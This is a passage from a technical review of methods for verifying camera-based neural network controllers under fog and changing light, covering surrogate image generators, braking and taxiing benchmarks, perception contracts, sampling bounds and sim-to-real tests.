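The blend is a straight line between two pictures, and real fog doesn't thicken along a straight line. Take full fog with a visibility of 100 m (under the 2% threshold), and let $t = \exp(-0.0391\,r)$ be the share of an object's contrast that survives at distance $r$ metres. Averaging the foggy picture with the clear one leaves a share of $(1+t)/2$. The uniform fog that would leave the same contrast at that distance has a visibility of

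$$V(r) = \frac{3.912\,r}{-\ln\big((1+t)/2\big)}.$$

| Distance of object | Contrast left in the half blend | Visibility of the matching fog |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 84% | about 221 m |
| 50 m | 57% | about 349 m |
| 100 m | 51% | about 581 m |

The half blend therefore does not depict any uniform fog. Changing $s$ doesn't fix this, because imitating fog with a visibility of 200 m would require an $s$ of 0.55 for objects at 10 m and 0.73 for objects at 50 m.

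The half blend also leaves distant markings too clear. At 100 m, it keeps 51% of the contrast, compared with 14% in the 200 m fog. A network that relies on distant markings could therefore pass at every value of $s$ and still fail in moderate fog. The paired renders at least account for distance correctly at full strength. An older encoding in *DeepCert* (2021) ignores distance and blends every pixel towards one fog colour by the same amount.

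Blending towards night or a low sun has similar problems. CARLA switches on the car's headlights at night, so an image blended halfway to night shows them half lit. Blending towards a low sun fades one set of shadows into another, whereas a sinking sun moves their edges. A value of $s$ therefore doesn't correspond to an hour or a sun height.

The engineer could fix the fog case by rendering a series of fogs, each 10% denser than the one before, and blending only between neighbours. Going from 1,000 m visibility to 100 m takes 25 steps. If fog follows Koschmieder's law, the blend within each step differs from true fog by less than 0.1% of the brightness scale, whatever the distance. A small pixel ball around the blend can cover that difference, so the proof would hold for every uniform fog in the range. CARLA's fog follows the law only roughly, so the engineer would have to measure the difference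 from extra renders at intermediate densities. Those measurements would again give no guarantee for the densities between them.

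## Building a camera model that a verifier can read

Blending two pictures covers a range of fog or light at one place on the road. A closed-loop proof also has to cover every place the vehicle could reach, including places it reaches by mistake, so the verifier needs a formula that gives the image for any state. CARLA and X-Plane don't supply one, and bound propagation can't push a range of positions through a rendering program. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate $g$:

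$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\ \pi(g(x_k, z_k))\big).$$

The latent $z$ accounts for differences between images taken from the same state. If $g$ contains only operations that a verifier can bound, such as weighted sums and ReLUs, the verifier can treat $g$ and the controller $\pi$ as a single network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that the combined network has only a few inputs, and that many safety requirements already refer to the state rather than to images. Whether the proof covers fog or a low sun depends on what $z$ represents.

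### Projecting known shapes

When a scene consists of flat shapes with known corners, the pinhole formula can serve as the camera model without any training. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this geometry to relate an aircraft's state to the inputs of the neural network that lands it on a runway.

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues divide space into regions within which the camera returns exactly the same picture. They can then run the network once to get its command for a whole region, instead of analysing the network. The drone in their experiments has a 35 mm lens and a sensor 25 mm wide with 49 columns of pixels, so the corner of an obstacle 10 m ahead stays in the same column while the drone moves up to 15 cm sideways. But the corners don't all change columns together, so with 100 corners at that distance, one of them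 changes column about every 1.5 mm the drone moves sideways.

The algorithm splits the starting region, runs the network once for each part, moves each part forward one control step, checks for collisions and splits again, so the number of parts can grow exponentially. A second version merges parts that receive the same command (left, straight or right) and then checks whether any collision it finds is real. In 18 tests with up to 286 triangles in the scene, the first version hit its 30-minute limit in nine, while the merging version reached a verdict in all 18, taking between half a minute and 45 minutes. However, the drone always started from a region of at most one cubic centimetre, flew about 9.5 m and never turned its camera.

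These scenes have no sun, shadows or fog, because each corner has a fixed colour. Adding them would undermine the method, which relies on pictures being exactly equal. A gradual change in light alters pixel values everywhere, and sensor noise makes two frames differ even if the drone hasn't moved.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, write the projection as a network with fixed weights. It first computes where each corner of a polygon lands in the image. Then, for every pixel, it computes one number $c_i$ per edge, whose sign shows on which side of that edge the pixel lies. The pixel is inside the polygon if all the signs agree, which is the case exactly when

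$$\sum_i |c_i| = \Big|\sum_i c_i\Big|.$$

For a triangle with edge values −3, −5 and −2, the sum of the absolute values and the absolute value of the sum are both 10, so the pixel is inside. If the last value is 2 instead, the first quantity is still 10 but the second is 6, so the pixel is outside. Since $|c| = \text{ReLU}(c) + \text{ReLU}(-c)$, ordinary network operations can compute both quantities.

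The inputs include the camera's roll, pitch and yaw, so an engineer can represent a slipped bracket as a range of pitch. The drawback is the model's size. At 640 × 480 pixels, a road sign made of two polygons needs about 6 million ReLUs and a set of runway markings needs 47 million, whereas the largest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has about 100,000. Santa Cruz and colleagues run the model at millions of camera poses, 50 mm and 5 degrees apart, instead of propagating bounds through it. They use the results to certify a separate network that estimates the camera's pose from a single image.

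The certified limits are loose. For the road sign, at distances of 0.35 to 1.5 m, the limit on position error is 434 mm. For a small copy of the runway markings, it is 2.03 m, which is larger than the 1.64 m maximum error from always guessing the middle of the permitted range. The allowance for the gaps between poses is also doubtful. For the sign, it assumes that the position estimate changes by at most 0.165 mm when the camera moves by 1 mm. An estimate that tracks the camera has to change by about 1 mm, and this estimator's median error was only 57 mm, so the assumption looks wrong and the limit may be too low.

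This model also leaves out light. It produces black-and-white images, and real pictures are
converted to the same form beforehand. Fog or glare would introduce errors during that conversion. The guarantee still holds if the pixel error is small enough, but an engineer would have to work out which fog densities and sun heights keep the error within the limit.

### Learning to draw the runway

Katz and colleagues instead trained the surrogate on examples, using a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the second network classifies images as coming from the generator or the simulator. The generator improves until its images are hard to tell from the simulator's.

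In the TaxiNet version, described by Akinwande and colleagues, the generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two latent variables, each between −0.8 and 0.8, and returns the 8 × 16 grey image that TaxiNet takes as input. The original generator had 2.76 million parameters, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller one, with 232,000, to imitate it. The smaller generator and TaxiNet are joined into one network with four inputs, and the verifier can check the 16,384 boxes of position and heading one at a time.

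Two images with the same sideways position and heading can still differ, for example because the aircraft is at another point along the runway, and the generator learns to produce such differences as the latents change. But no value of either latent corresponds to a particular time of day or stretch of tarmac. Latent values between −0.8 and 0.8 may produce images that the camera would never capture and miss some that it would. The generator also can't add fog at any latent value if every training image shows a clear morning.

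### Keeping each state with its own command

A verifier can compute bounds that are far too loose even with a good surrogate. Suppose a state $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the controller moves it by $u = -0.5x$ at each step. The next state is $0.5x$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If the verifier bounds $x$ and $u$ separately and then adds the bounds, it gets a range of −0.5 to 1, because it pairs states with commands computed for other states. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.001 wide, but the computed range is about 58 wide.

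Cai and colleagues reduce this error by composing the generator, the controller and the dynamics into one network, so that each state keeps its own command. They also unroll the loop, combining several steps into one larger network to keep this connection from step to step. The larger network is harder to analyse and has more latents. With two state variables and four latents that change at every step, five unrolled steps have 22 inputs.

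### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues tested this on a new benchmark, in which a car in CARLA must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state is the distance $d$ in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. Every 0.05 seconds,

$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u),$$

where $u$ is a braking command between 0 and 1. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and another turns this estimate and the true speed into $u$. The starts cover distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, divided into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

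For many of these cells, the outcome follows from the equations alone, without the camera. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² even when it doesn't brake, so from 10 m/s it stops within about 20 m whatever the image shows. Full braking from the same speed takes about 6.6 m, so the camera affects the outcome at 10 m/s only when the car starts between 6.6 and 20 m away. Repeating this calculation for every cell shows that about 3,780 are safe whatever the networks do, and about 3,300 contain a start from which no braking could prevent a crash. The camera can affect the result only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

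Using a GAN that generates grey images, Cai and colleagues verified 2,669 cells, falsified 3,463 and left 3,868 unresolved. Each of the four latent variables ranged from −0.01 to 0.01. A verified cell is safe for every image the GAN can generate within that range, but because the latent variables have no units, nobody can tell whether the range includes dusk.

### Removing the latent

Geng and colleagues argue that a latent without physical meaning does more harm than good in verification, because it makes the set of possible images much larger than the set the camera produces. Their generator, which they call a deterministic world model, takes only the state as input and returns one image for each state.

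They train it with two penalties. The first penalises differences between the drawn image and the real one, with more weight on pixels that affect the controller's command. They identify these pixels by blanking out small patches and measuring how much the command changes. The second penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the two images.

They compared this generator with a GAN on a CARLA braking task and three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each box of starting states, the verifier computed the interval between the lowest and highest possible robustness scores. It can reach a verdict only if that interval excludes zero. The interval was 1.9 to 69 times narrower without the latent, and in the braking task its width fell from 1.83 to 0.48.

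Most of the tightening came from removing the latent, since the braking interval had already shrunk to 0.57 without the penalty on commands. The penalty had more effect on behaviour, reducing the average command error from 0.248 to 0.018 in a task where a car has to climb a hill. In the braking task, the deterministic model's commands were nearly five times as accurate as the GAN's, but its advantage was much smaller in complete runs, which deviated from the real ones by 4.5% of the state range, compared with 5.3% for the GAN.

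The penalty on commands ties the generator to one controller. When Geng and colleagues gave it a very large weight, the runs remained accurate while the pictures got up to 11 times worse. They note that the generator then fits the controller rather than the camera, so they chose a small weight. An engineer who retrains the controller should still recheck the generator.

Even without a latent variable, the image part of the loop remained the main source of looseness. Geng and colleagues estimated its share by replacing the computed range of commands with a densely sampled one. The image part caused 67 to 78% of the looseness on average, and more for large boxes of starting states.

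They also tried a harder version of the braking task in which brake strength and the car's base deceleration were unknown constants within stated ranges. This is one way to include a slippery road in the proof. Their method splits the set of starts along the variable that most changes the sequence of commands, and it made 53% of its splits on these two constants, even though neither appears in the image. After 800 seconds, 56% of the set was still undecided, the best result of the eight methods they compared.

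In the three standard exercises, a simple program draws the picture from the state, with no weather, so the GAN's latent had no real variation to represent. The deterministic model's gains over the GAN therefore measure what is lost by including a meaningless latent, and are weak evidence of what would be lost by covering real changes in light.

Geng and colleagues caution that their generator may struggle with cluttered backgrounds or large lighting variations. Suppose a patch of road has a brightness of 0.8 at noon and 0.2 at dusk. A generator trained with squared error on equal numbers of noon and dusk images, with no input for the time of day, will draw the patch at 0.5. A proof based on that generator covers neither noon nor dusk. Training a separate generator for each hour would avoid the averaging, but the proofs would not cover the times in between.

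### Sun height as an input

The generator of Akinwande and colleagues varies its images again, this time with latents that stand for measured conditions. The state enters at the first layer, and later layers build up the picture from coarse to fine, so the distance sets the size and position of the obstacle. The latent enters near the end, where it changes the feature maps, which are the intermediate pictures inside the generator. Each feature map $h$ becomes

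$$h' = (1 + \gamma(z))\,h + \beta(z),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are straight-line functions of $z$. The generator applies the same kind of change once more to the image itself. Both changes act on a whole map at once, so they can brighten or darken the scene but can't move the obstacle.

The verifier has standard bounds for every other layer, but the product of $\gamma(z)$ and $h$ needs its own because both factors vary. Akinwande and colleagues enclose the product between planes using the McCormick relaxation. If $\gamma(z)$ lies between 0 and 0.5 and $h$ between 1 and 3, these bounds can be off by up to 0.25 on either side. Halving both ranges reduces the maximum error to a quarter.

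The sun's height is the only latent in the colour version of the benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 drives in CARLA, each with its own sun height between 0 and 90 degrees, and trained the generator to reproduce each frame from the car's state and the sun's height, so a latent value of 30 degrees means the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. The generator has only about 29,000 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

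This simplicity limits how the light can change. Together, the two changes make each pixel's brightness a quadratic function of the sun's height, before a final function compresses it into the allowed range. The brightness can therefore switch between rising and falling at most once as the sun climbs from horizon to zenith. A thin shadow that darkens a pixel for only a few degrees of sun height would probably disappear from the model.

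### How closely the surrogates match

Akinwande and colleagues compared each surrogate with simulator images that they had not used to train their own models. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), which is a typical pixel error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the structural similarity (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

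| Scene | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN (small version) | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

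The world models do better than the GANs in every scene with no more parameters, but the comparison favours them somewhat. The colour world model received the true sun height of each test frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. The grey world model didn't receive the sun height, and its RMSE was only 10% lower than the GAN's, compared with 38% lower in colour. These measures also depend on how closely an image matches each frame, which the world model learns to do, whereas a GAN learns to draw plausible images.

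An error of 0.118 is still large, about twice the 0.057 difference between the white line and the tarmac in the earlier fog example. Neither measure shows whether the errors fall on parts of the picture that affect braking.

### What the verifier could decide

Akinwande and colleagues' procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it computes forward from the cell to enclose all reachable states, splitting the cell where the bounds are too loose. For the cells that remain, it tries unrolling. It then works backward from the crash to enclose all the states that could still lead to one, and checks that the car can't be in any of them.

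| Surrogate and method | GPU-hours | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

(A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor. Cai and colleagues don't name theirs, so the first figure isn't directly comparable with the others.)

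On the grey benchmark, backward analysis verified 3,774 cells, almost exactly the number in which the car stops without braking. These are probably the same cells. They include all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues verified, so the earlier method may not have verified any cell in which the image matters. By the same reasoning, the new procedure verified about 2,760 such cells, a bigger advance than it appears from the totals. Almost all the computing time went into cells that the earlier method had left unresolved. Unrolling decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it helped so little.

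Akinwande and colleagues report that the procedure resolves over 80% of the cells for colour, but this figure overstates the result because most of those cells don't depend on the camera. Of the 2,900 or so that do, it has verified about 900 and falsified about 190, a little over a third in total. It hasn't yet analysed most of the others, so nearly all the unresolved cells may just need more time. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, or 150 days on one GPU.

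For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the original benchmark's attention-based vision network, which is harder to bound, with a convolutional one. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network estimated distances more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 m instead of 0.38 m. Choosing a controller that is easier to verify can therefore mean accepting less accurate distance estimates.

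### What the sun-height result covers

A verified cell in the colour experiment is safe for every sun height from 0 to 90 degrees, as long as the surrogate is accurate. None of the earlier surrogates allows a similar claim about light. But only sun height varies, so the result doesn't cover night, fog, rain, a change in the sun's direction or a slipped camera.

The verification also lets the sun's height jump at every step, although it was constant in each training drive. Each frame can still resemble the training images, because the generator draws one frame at a time and has learned the whole range of sun heights. Some cells may be falsified only by a run in which the sun's height jumps. This can affect only the 190 or so falsified cells that depend on the camera, because in each of the others the car crashes from at least one point in the cell under any light.

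Adding more conditions would require changes to the generator as well as new latents. Camera pitch moves every edge in the picture, which rescaling feature maps can't do, so pitch would have to enter at the first layer together with the state. Fog fades distant objects more than near ones, so the generator would have to separate near from far in its feature maps before a latent could represent fog density. More training data would also be needed. Akinwande and colleagues used 150 of their drives for training, which gives one sun height about every 0.6 degrees. Spread over a grid of sun height, sun direction and fog density, 150 drives would give only about five values of each.

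## Bounding the perception error instead of modelling the image

A learned image generator has to reproduce the whole picture, but TaxiNet's steering law uses only two numbers from it, the estimated position and heading. An engineer can instead bound the error in those two numbers without modelling the image. A perception contract gives these bounds for each state of the robot. Lin and colleagues already proved safety against every estimation error within given bounds, but someone still has to find out how large the errors become in fog or at dusk.

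### What a contract has to satisfy

Write $h$ for the vision network and $\kappa$ for the law that turns its estimates into commands. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a contract as a map $M$ that assigns a set of permitted estimates to each state and meets two conditions. The first, conformance, requires every estimate to lie in the permitted set:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall e \in E:\quad h(S(x,e)) \in M(x).$$

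The second, correctness, requires every run of

$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k, \kappa(y_k)\big), \qquad y_k \in M(x_k),$$

to stay safe from every permitted start. If both hold, the real loop is safe under every condition in $E$, including conditions that change at every step, because $M(x_k)$ allows any permitted estimate each time.

Correctness doesn't involve images or the perception network, so ordinary control theory can handle it. Conformance still involves the camera, and Mitra and colleagues point out that tools for verifying neural networks can't prove it, because it compares an estimate with a true position that is not an input to the network. Engineers have to test it instead, on images taken from known positions, which are much easier to get in a simulator than on a real runway.

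The region $X$ must contain every state the robot reaches, but those states depend on the contract. Li and colleagues avoid this circularity by choosing a large region first, then checking that the computed runs stay inside it.

A small example shows why the bound should depend on the state. A vehicle halves its estimated offset from a line at each step, so with an estimation error $b$ its true offset becomes

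$$p' = p - 0.5\,(p + b) = 0.5\,p - 0.5\,b.$$

The vehicle starts up to 2 m from the line and has to settle within 0.5 m of it. Suppose the error is at most $0.2 + 0.3\,|p|$ metres, since the camera sees the line less well from further away. Then $|p'| \le 0.65\,|p| + 0.1$, and the vehicle settles within 0.29 m. With a single limit for all positions, the engineer would have to use the largest error, 0.8 m, and could prove only that the vehicle settles within 0.8 m. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about the environment: a uniform error limit works when conditions hardly vary, but becomes too restrictive as they vary more.

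If fog raises the constant part of the error from 0.2 to 0.5 m, the guaranteed distance grows to 0.71 m and the proof fails. A single contract for clear and foggy weather has to allow the fog's errors in both, so the proof fails even for clear days. The engineer can write a separate contract for each condition, or exclude all fog that raises the constant part above 0.35 m.

### Working back from the safety requirement

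In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) calculate how much error the controller can tolerate and then measure how often the network stays within it. Their main example is a simulated electric car that keeps its lane with LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings. They divide offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15 degrees into 40, 80 or 160 cells, with at least 300 images for each cell.

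In each cell, a linear fit predicts the network's typical estimate from the true position, which accounts for any steady bias. An optimiser then finds the estimate nearest to this prediction that would make the car break the requirement, and the permitted set is a ball around the prediction that stops just short of that estimate. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs, verified the steering code with these balls in place of the camera and network.

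With the finest division, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the ball in several cells. In a band of other cells, including those where the car was centred and pointing straight, hardly any did. The proof required that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. In the halving example, this means $|b| \le |p|$, so the allowed perception error is 1 m for a vehicle 1 m from the line and zero for a vehicle on it. The low scores near the centre therefore reflect a strict proof requirement in a place where the car is in little danger.

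The images came from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. When Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, more estimates fell inside the balls. They didn't test day and dawn separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether estimation is harder by day or at dawn.

### Which light is safe for landing

Li and colleagues adjust the set of conditions as well as the contract. In their main case study, a simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away at 10 m/s and has to stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. A network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of position, heading and pitch. The environment vector has two entries: the ambient brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of the sun to the runway, from about −6 to 34 degrees. (A spotlight stands in for the sun.)

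The procedure samples about 40,000 combinations of state and light, renders the images and runs the vision system on them. Regression gives the centre of the set of permitted estimates at each state, and a second fit gives a radius large enough for the sets to contain at least 91% of the samples. A reachability tool then computes every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates stay inside these sets.

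If all those positions lie inside the boxes, the procedure stops and returns the contract with its conditions. If some lie outside, it splits the set of starting states, removes the light conditions with the worst estimates, and fits a new contract to what remains. It never removes the nominal condition, which has a brightness of 1.0 and a sun angle of zero. If at some moment all the computed positions lie outside the box, the procedure reports those starting states and conditions as a counterexample.

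After 12 rounds, it had removed much of the brightness range below 0.6 and above 1.15. It had also removed a region near the nominal brightness, from 0.95 to 1.1, with the sun at about 14 to 23 degrees, where glare hides the runway's key points. At the same sun angles, the system worked reliably at a brightness of 0.4 to 0.6 because the sun made up for the dim surroundings.

Excluding a lighting condition means only that the proof did not succeed for it, so Li and colleagues simulated ten landings under excluded light. Eight broke the requirement, while all 30 simulated under accepted light met it. When they widened the range of starting heights from 4 m to 40 m, the procedure returned a counterexample instead, and all 30 landings simulated from it failed. They mention a similar analysis of fog and rain but don't report its results.

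The guarantee for the accepted conditions is weaker than the word "contract" suggests. The proof requires every estimate to lie in its permitted set, but the fitted contract contained only 92.4% of the samples. On the 30 accepted landings, it contained 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates, and one landing left the region that the reachability tool had computed, though it stayed inside the boxes. The proof therefore applies only to a hypothetical vision system whose estimates always satisfy the contract. The direct evidence for the real system is 30 landings without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about 10% at 95% confidence.

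### How many images a bound needs

Suppose the engineer has fixed a contract and tests it on $n$ fresh, independent images from one condition without seeing a violation. By the same reasoning as for simulated runs without a failure, to claim a violation rate of at most $p$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, the engineer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 1\%$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is 688 images. A single violation among them raises the number to about 920.

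With six conditions, such as three times of day under two kinds of sky, the engineer usually wants 99.9% confidence that all six claims are true. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, so the engineer sets $\delta = 0.001/6$ for each claim. That takes 866 images per condition, or 5,196 in total. Spreading 688 images evenly over the six conditions would support a claim only about the average violation rate, and a 1% average allows a 6% rate in one condition if the other five have no violations.

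Dividing the states as well requires more images. Forty cells of position and heading under six conditions make 240 claims, and each claim needs 1,233 images, for a total of about 296,000. At 23 milliseconds per image, as in Chakraborty and Bansal's set-up, this takes just under two hours of computing.

Li and colleagues need far more images per claim because they tolerate violations and want to know the rate to within one percentage point. Their formula, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

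$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

which gives about 34,500 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the same $\delta$. The inequality assumes that the contract was fixed before anyone drew the samples, but their procedure fits the contract to those same samples. A very flexible fit could contain 91% of them and far fewer new ones. With a simple fit and 40,000 samples the difference is probably small, and a fresh set of test images would settle it.

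These counts assume that the test images come from the same distribution as the images in service. Suppose a misleading strip spoils the view along 1.5 m of a 150 m stretch of runway. If the engineer samples positions evenly, the strip affects 1% of the images, and the contract may pass. But every aircraft taxis through that 1.5 m and, at 5 m/s and 33 images a second, captures about ten bad images in a row. Hsieh and colleagues therefore warn against reading their percentages as the probability that the car is safe.

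A rate of 1% per image is also high for a whole run. A 30-second run contains about 1,000 images, so to keep the chance of any violation in a run below one in a thousand, the rate per image must be about one in a million. Showing this takes 6.9 million clean samples for each condition. The engineer could instead treat a complete run as one sample. Then 688 clean runs would show that at most 1% of runs break the contract, regardless of how the errors within a run are related. But 688 accident-free runs would bound the accident rate directly, without a contract. The contract is worth the extra work when the steering law may change later, because the engineer can repeat the proof without rendering new images as long as the vehicle stays in the sampled region.

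### Error frequencies in a Markov model

An engineer can record how often each error occurs instead of setting a hard limit. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* does this for Boeing's TaxiNet, using 11,108 labelled images. The study sorts positions into five bands across the taxiway and headings into left, straight and right. A confusion matrix then counts how often the network gives each estimate for each true value. Of 7,035 images with a straight heading, for example, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right.

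Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability (0.675, 0.304 and 0.021 in this row). The study combines these probabilities with a simple controller and simple dynamics to form a Markov chain, a model in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. The program PRISM then calculates the chance that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees. This calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

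The published frequencies and control rules are enough to follow one path to failure by hand. An aircraft on the centreline, pointing straight, wrongly turns right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network reads its heading as left. In the next band, it fails to correct and carries straight on with a probability of 20%. In the outermost band, the same mistake has a probability of 17% and takes it off the taxiway. The product is about 0.9% within three steps. (The model moves the aircraft by a whole band at a time, so this number says little about the real system.)

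Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, but a shadow that causes the first error may well cause the next two. The matrices specify how often each error occurs, but not how often all three occur in the same run, so the probability of this path could be anywhere from zero to 17%.

The same assumption affects the study's safety check. A rule based on the network's internal values rejects suspicious images, and the system takes another picture, up to ten times, before it aborts. The network was more accurate on the 82.1% of images that passed (76% correct headings instead of 70%). If each image is independent of the others, the probability of ten rejections in a row is about one in 30 million. In fog, however, each image looks much like the last, so ten rejections in a row could be common.

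Separate matrices for each condition remove part of the problem. Suppose half the images are taken at dusk and half at noon, and the network misreads the heading in 40% of the dusk images and none of the noon ones. The pooled error rate is 20%, so a model built on it gives three misreadings in a row a probability of 0.8%. Separate matrices would give 6.4% at dusk and 3.2% overall. The TaxiNet study pools all its images into one matrix and leaves a wider variety of environmental conditions to future work. Even a matrix for dusk alone would treat the errors caused by a shadow across twenty metres of tarmac as independent from frame to frame.

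Some vision systems carry information from one frame to the next by design. In a second case study by Li and colleagues, a racing drone estimates its position from the current image and its earlier estimates, so the same place in the same fog can produce different errors depending on the route the drone took. To allow for this, they sampled along the planned flight path, and they aimed for only 70% conformance because the system was very sensitive. The accepted conditions shrank to a region around clear air and bright light. All 20 simulated flights inside that region succeeded, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed.

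Probabilities estimated from low counts are also uncertain. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading was read as right, and the model gives that error a probability of zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence. The study also computes confidence intervals for the failure probability, but they leave out transitions that never appeared in the data. The calculation could not go beyond a horizon of four steps within a two-hour limit.

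### Checking the model in a new place

The TaxiNet study assumes that the distribution of images stays the same over time. Li and colleagues' University of Florida review of published assumptions gives "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that tests can disprove. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* includes such a test in the guarantee.

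The probability intervals in its model are confidence intervals around the measured error frequencies. If an error occurred in 20 of 200 images, a 95% interval runs from about 6% to 15%. A model checker then picks the most harmful probabilities within the intervals and computes the lowest resulting chance of a safe run, $1-\beta$.

For a new environment, the engineer collects new estimates with known true states and uses Bayes' rule to work out which error distributions are plausible there. The share of those distributions that lies inside the original intervals is the confidence, $1-\gamma$, that the old model still applies. Then, with confidence $1-\gamma$, a run in the new environment is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$.

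Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit, but they also lower the guaranteed safety because the model checker has to allow for worse cases. The experiments show this trade-off in both test systems. The guarantee also depends on the division into cells. For a simulated agent that has to reach a target, the guaranteed chance of success rose from 7% to 70% when the researchers shrank the cells from 0.8 to 0.75 units, with no change to the agent. In the other system, a car that climbs a hill using noisy images, the reported guarantees of 99.9% apply when the car starts a few steps from the top at nearly full speed.

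Confidence in the new environment is a median over all cells, because cells with little data would otherwise lower it. A median of 0.7 means that at least half the cells score 0.7 or more, and the rest could score zero. If fog ruined the estimates only near the edges of a runway, where errors matter most, the median might barely change. The paper's theorem covers the most conservative way of combining the cells, not the median used in the experiments.

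In the target-reaching test, four environments identical to the original scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten shifted ones scored zero. The researchers created the shifts by adding a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units to the estimated target position, not by changing the weather. This error was larger than the target's radius of 2 units, and it reduced the agent's success rate from 100% to 50% or less. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they couldn't be certain whether the original model still covered them. A light mist that makes the estimates slightly worse would probably be one of these smaller shifts.

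## How far the results carry over to real cameras and larger controllers

A perception contract that holds on thousands of rendered images may still fail on a real runway, because real camera images of fog don't exactly match simulated ones. The robot may also meet conditions that the engineer left out of $E$, such as dust. Its controller may be far larger than any network in the proofs described so far. Evidence on one of these gaps does little to close the others, since even perfectly rendered fog doesn't show how the robot will behave in dust.

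### Comparing simulated and real images

Write $S_{\text{sim}}$ for the simulator's sensor mapping and $S$ for the real one. The most direct test places both cameras in the same state under the same conditions and averages the difference over all pixels:

$$D_{\text{image}} = \text{mean}\,\big|S_{\text{sim}}(x,e) - S(x,e)\big|.$$

This number can be small even when the simulator gets the most important part of the scene wrong. For example, suppose a white line of brightness 0.6 covers 1% of the picture, on tarmac of brightness 0.2. A simulator that leaves out the line has an average error of 0.004. A simulator that draws everything correctly but makes the whole picture 0.004 too bright has the same average error, and nobody would notice the difference in brightness.

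A second test compares what the vision network $h$ makes of the two images:

$$D_{\text{network}} = \big|h(S_{\text{sim}}(x,e)) - h(S(x,e))\big|.$$

This would immediately expose the missing line and catch cases like the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues rejected, which matched CARLA's pixels well but not the steering. The result applies only to the network tested.

Even a close match on single images doesn't show whether errors last as long in real fog as in simulated fog, and lasting errors take a car much further off course than scattered ones. The closed-loop test therefore compares complete runs from the same start, for example by their smallest distance to the unsafe set:

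$$D_{\text{loop}} = \big|V_{\text{sim}}(x_0,e) - V(x_0,e)\big|.$$

This is the comparison that bears directly on safety. It is also the most expensive, because it requires a real vehicle in real weather on a course where the vehicle can fail without causing harm.

### Openpilot on rollers

Testers can make closed-loop tests less dangerous by keeping the real vehicle and simulating only its camera images. Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, put a 2019 Toyota RAV4 on rollers, where it could accelerate, brake and steer in place. The CARLA simulator sent images straight to Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, which operated the car's real controls. The measured wheel speeds and steering angle then moved a virtual car through CARLA. For comparison, the researchers repeated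 the runs with CARLA's own vehicle physics in place of the Toyota.

In the main test, the car approached a stationary vehicle at a set speed of 30 mph. Many runs with the real car ended in a collision or a near miss, while the software-only runs showed little sign of danger. CARLA rendered the images in both versions, so the difference comes from how the car responded to its commands. The simulated car reacted more sharply than the real one and had the wheelbase of a Tesla Model Y, so a vehicle model fitted more closely to the real car might have revealed some of the failures that these software-only runs missed.

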